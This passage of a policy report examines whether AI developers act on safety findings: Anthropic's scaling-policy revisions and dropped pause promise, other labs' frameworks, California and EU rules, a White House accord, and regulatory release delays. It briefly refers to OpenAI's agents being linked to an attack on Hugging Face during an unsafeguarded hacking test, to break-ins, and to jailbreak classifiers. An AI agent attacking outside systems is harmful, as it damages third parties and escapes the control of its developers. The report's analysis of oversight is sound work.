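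OpenAI reported this change itself, and it was easy to make because no customer was waiting for the model. The company published the account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, but it had restored access several weeks earlier, so the new monitoring was in place before the attack. OpenAI (2026) says it deliberately left these safeguards off in the hacking test to measure what the models could do without them. The near miss had led the company to protect itself from one model in one setting, but not in the hacking test, where the danger was much the same.

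Companies have also changed some releases without a public disaster. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and restricted Mythos Preview before any of the summer's incidents became known. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o only after customers had used it, but it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of what its staff found. The timing weakens the GPT-6.1 example, however, because the decision came two months after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI may have been more willing to act on warnings.

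The public record probably exaggerates how often companies wait for a disaster before acting, because a disaster also prompts them to disclose what they did. Anthropic described its February rollback and April freeze in a post about its response to the break-ins. If nobody had found the break-ins, Anthropic would have had less reason to publish that account, and outsiders might have known far less about two of the clearest cases of a developer interrupting training because of its own findings.

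## Do safety policies and laws make companies act on findings?

Developers promise in their safety frameworks to respond to particular findings in specific ways, and California and the European Union now give some of these promises legal force. A developer that has made such a promise can act on a finding before something goes wrong. If developers keep these promises, the obligation attached to a finding may matter more than its format.

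### How an if-then commitment works

Most safety frameworks rest on if-then commitments: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain safeguards before it goes further. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls developing the idea with METR in 2023, before he joined Anthropic.

1. Name a capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.
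2. Choose a test for it, and the result that counts as reaching the threshold.
3. List the safeguards that a model above the threshold requires.
4. Promise to hold back training or release until those safeguards are ready.

In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) listed tasks a model would need to master to copy itself and survive without human help. If a model succeeded at 50% of them, Anthropic would have to make its weights hard for criminals and expensive for governments to steal before training the model further. It also couldn't release the model until thorough red-teaming had found no risk of catastrophe.

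A tester who measured 55% wouldn't have to persuade anyone that the result was dangerous or work out a remedy, because the company had already decided what counted as dangerous and how to respond. The finding would feed into an existing decision process, much as better wording for a tax letter did in cities that already sent one.

The company still chooses the test, interprets the result and can amend the policy. Anthropic has used all of these powers. In October 2024 it stopped naming its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often, and instead asked staff to argue that a model was far from the threshold. At the same time it downgraded the 50% rule to a "checkpoint" that required only more testing and preparation, because it no longer thought those skills required the stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the level above ASL-3 before training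 a model that needed ASL-3, and two months later Claude Opus 4 became the first such model.

Anthropic publishes these changes with its reasons, and some of the reasons are good. But because it can change a promised response as the condition that triggers it approaches, the policy binds the company less tightly than a reader of the 2023 version might have thought.

Small changes in wording can decide whether a finding counts under a safety policy. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automating AI research three times between February and July 2026. In the July version, a model can reach the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed and AI's own contribution is a plausible cause. If progress normally multiplies the effective scale of training by 9 in a year, doubling the speed means multiplying it by 81 (9 × 9) in a year.

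Now suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly increase from ninefold to threefold, and help from AI brought it back to ninefold. AI has doubled the speed of progress, since two years of threefold increases (3 × 3 = 9) now happen in one. But Anthropic wouldn't count this, because overall progress is no faster than before. It argues that such a trend might continue without accelerating. That is reasonable, but it means researchers could correctly find that AI had doubled the pace of research without triggering any action.

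### What the promise achieved

Karnofsky's account is the best evidence that a policy can change what a company does. He believes Anthropic wouldn't have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons without a policy very like the one it had. Researchers prioritized classifiers that block such requests largely because the policy required that resistance. Engineers then had to fit the classifiers into the product, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners who sold access to the models had to run the same classifiers. Declaring the goal publicly made it easier to get help from people who had other priorities.

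The person reporting this change helped invent these policies, and his account is more believable because he also lists their drawbacks. He isn't sure the classifiers were worth all the effort spent on them, and he worries that the policy's focus on protecting model weights drew attention away from routine security work.

Having to publish can also affect a decision. When staff at Anthropic wanted to loosen a classifier or exempt a customer, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next report on safeguards. This made people justify the change before they made it, although it didn't forbid anything.

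The policy worked less well at the next level up, where Anthropic would have had to protect its weights from governments. Its leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching that level within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time except to pause development, potentially for years, or to restrict the models heavily enough to have a similar effect. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to that pressure, but a test is less trustworthy when an unwelcome result would halt the work of the company running it.

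### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training or delay releases whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities, even if other companies' models were just as dangerous. The second version, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was passing the same capability threshold without equivalent protections. In February 2026 the company removed the promise to pause.

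Anthropic gave competition as its main reason. It argued that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as quoted by Futurism.

Karnofsky adds that a pause might not even work as a warning. More than nine months after adopting ASL-3 as a precaution, and despite a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk from biological weapons was high. A company that paused during such a long period of uncertainty might convince nobody and seem to be raising a false alarm.

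GovAI, an AI policy research institute, was at first fairly negative about the revision. It thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because it no longer faced the public scrutiny, and perhaps regulation, that breaking an explicit promise would have brought. GovAI also thought other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and that if competition was the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for laws that bind every company. It became more positive on closer reading, partly because it had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and partly because it valued the new risk reports. It still objected that Anthropic largely evaluates its own work. Some people had lost trust in Anthropic, which had let them believe the old promise was firmer than it was.

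Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of them can show that they have catastrophic risks under control. It would lose relatively little by delaying in either case. The promise doesn't cover a close race against at least one careless rival, when a company is most tempted to go ahead. In April, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too.

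An announcement in November 2026 partly supports the revision. Anthropic said it had reached its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. As Karnofsky understood the old policy, reaching the equivalent threshold would have required security against governments, and so probably a long pause. The new policy required only steps a company can take while it keeps operating, such as keeping complete logs of its AI development, running alignment assessments and having an outsider review its risk report. The announcement fits his argument that companies are more honest about danger when honesty has milder consequences for them, although METR's published estimate had also made denial harder.

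Twenty days later, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks, although its policy didn't clearly require this. It might extend the delay if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory in January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A company can evidently delay a model without having promised to, but a six-week delay it chose is much easier to accept than the years-long delay the old policy might have required.

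Anthropic now sets itself public goals that it calls ambitious but achievable. One was to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. This suggests that a public goal can lead a company to do safety work without the threat of a pause, though Anthropic both set the target and judged the result.

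### OpenAI, Google and the rest

OpenAI and Google use similar if-then commitments. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI measures how much more a model helps a novice make a weapon than the tools available in 2021 did. Google compares its models with a world without generative AI. With either baseline, a company can't call its model harmless just because a rival's model already gives the same help. According to METR, Google also has thresholds for manipulation and for models that might escape human control.

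Companies' safety promises are often vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

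Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and often didn't make clear who would make the final decision. The scores are based on written policies rather than behaviour, and a company may act better than its policy requires. But when a policy only commits a company to "consider" a step, outsiders can hardly tell whether it has kept that commitment.

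### What California, the EU and the White House require

California's SB 53, a law passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also assess and manage catastrophic risks from models used inside the company and send summaries of those assessments to the state every quarter (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026).

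The law therefore obliges a company to act on a finding mainly where its own framework commits it to act. A developer could be fined for releasing a model above some threshold if it had promised to withhold it, but probably not if it had promised only to consider withholding it, which gives companies a reason to promise less. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in its evaluation work with Accenture. Stelling and colleagues add that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so a change to its better-known policy doesn't necessarily change what California can enforce.

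The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk for each danger, including at least one that their model hasn't yet reached, and may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. If a finding leads them to judge the risks unacceptable, they must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it. The company still decides how much risk is acceptable and makes the first judgement of whether a model exceeds it, but it has to give its framework to the EU's AI Office, which can question both decisions.

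The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire the outside auditors by 31 December, and that control standards and board reviews are due in January. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they finish the standards the auditors are to check.

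An auditor could give a company's board findings that most outside researchers have no reliable way to deliver. But nobody can use a voluntary accord to force the board to act. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms partly as "police yourselves". However, the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

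### How often has regulation held back a model?

Regulation can delay AI products, though the best data are about privacy. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* compared EU and UK release dates with US ones for 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

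The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Products that handled images, sound or live video had more trouble than text products. Nine cases had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the study period, and the EU couldn't enforce them until August 2026, after the data ends, so it is too early to conclude that they have no effect.

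Data protection law probably delayed so many products because companies faced specific duties and regulators willing to enforce them, without a safety researcher having to persuade anyone. Companies could also usually respond by launching elsewhere first, as Anthropic did when it brought the web version of Claude 3 Opus to the EU 71 days late. Such a delay protects Europeans' data in the meantime, but it would do little about a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because a virus made elsewhere with its help could still reach Europe.

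Delays became rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 the companies didn't hold back any publicly released model from the EU or UK. GovAI suggests that US national security rules may now be the greater barrier. Export controls led Anthropic to pull Claude Fable, which had been widely available, and the restricted version of Claude Mythos. A government order like that can take a model off the market far more reliably than a safety framework can.

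### Competition, lawsuits, staff and the press

Competition is the strongest force against acting on a costly finding, and Anthropic gave it as the reason for changing its policy. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. But competition can occasionally help, since Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost. Investors don't always punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its November delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

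Lawsuits can make it riskier for a company to ignore a warning. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the company introduced parental controls the following month, though the timing alone doesn't establish that the lawsuit was the cause. The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage research. Plaintiffs can use a written warning that executives ignored, so executives can protect themselves either by acting on the warning or by preventing anyone from writing one.

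Staff and journalists have more influence when a company has made a specific promise. An employee can report a breach, and a journalist can describe it in a sentence, whereas a complaint that the company is generally careless is easy to dispute. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's old policy worked mostly because everyone at the company knew the policy's goals were public and had the leaders' support. He expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to remain a strong incentive, though a weaker one than the threat of having to stop training. These pressures are probably strong enough to get a filter built on time, but they didn't stop Anthropic from removing its promise to pause, even though the company knew the change would upset people.
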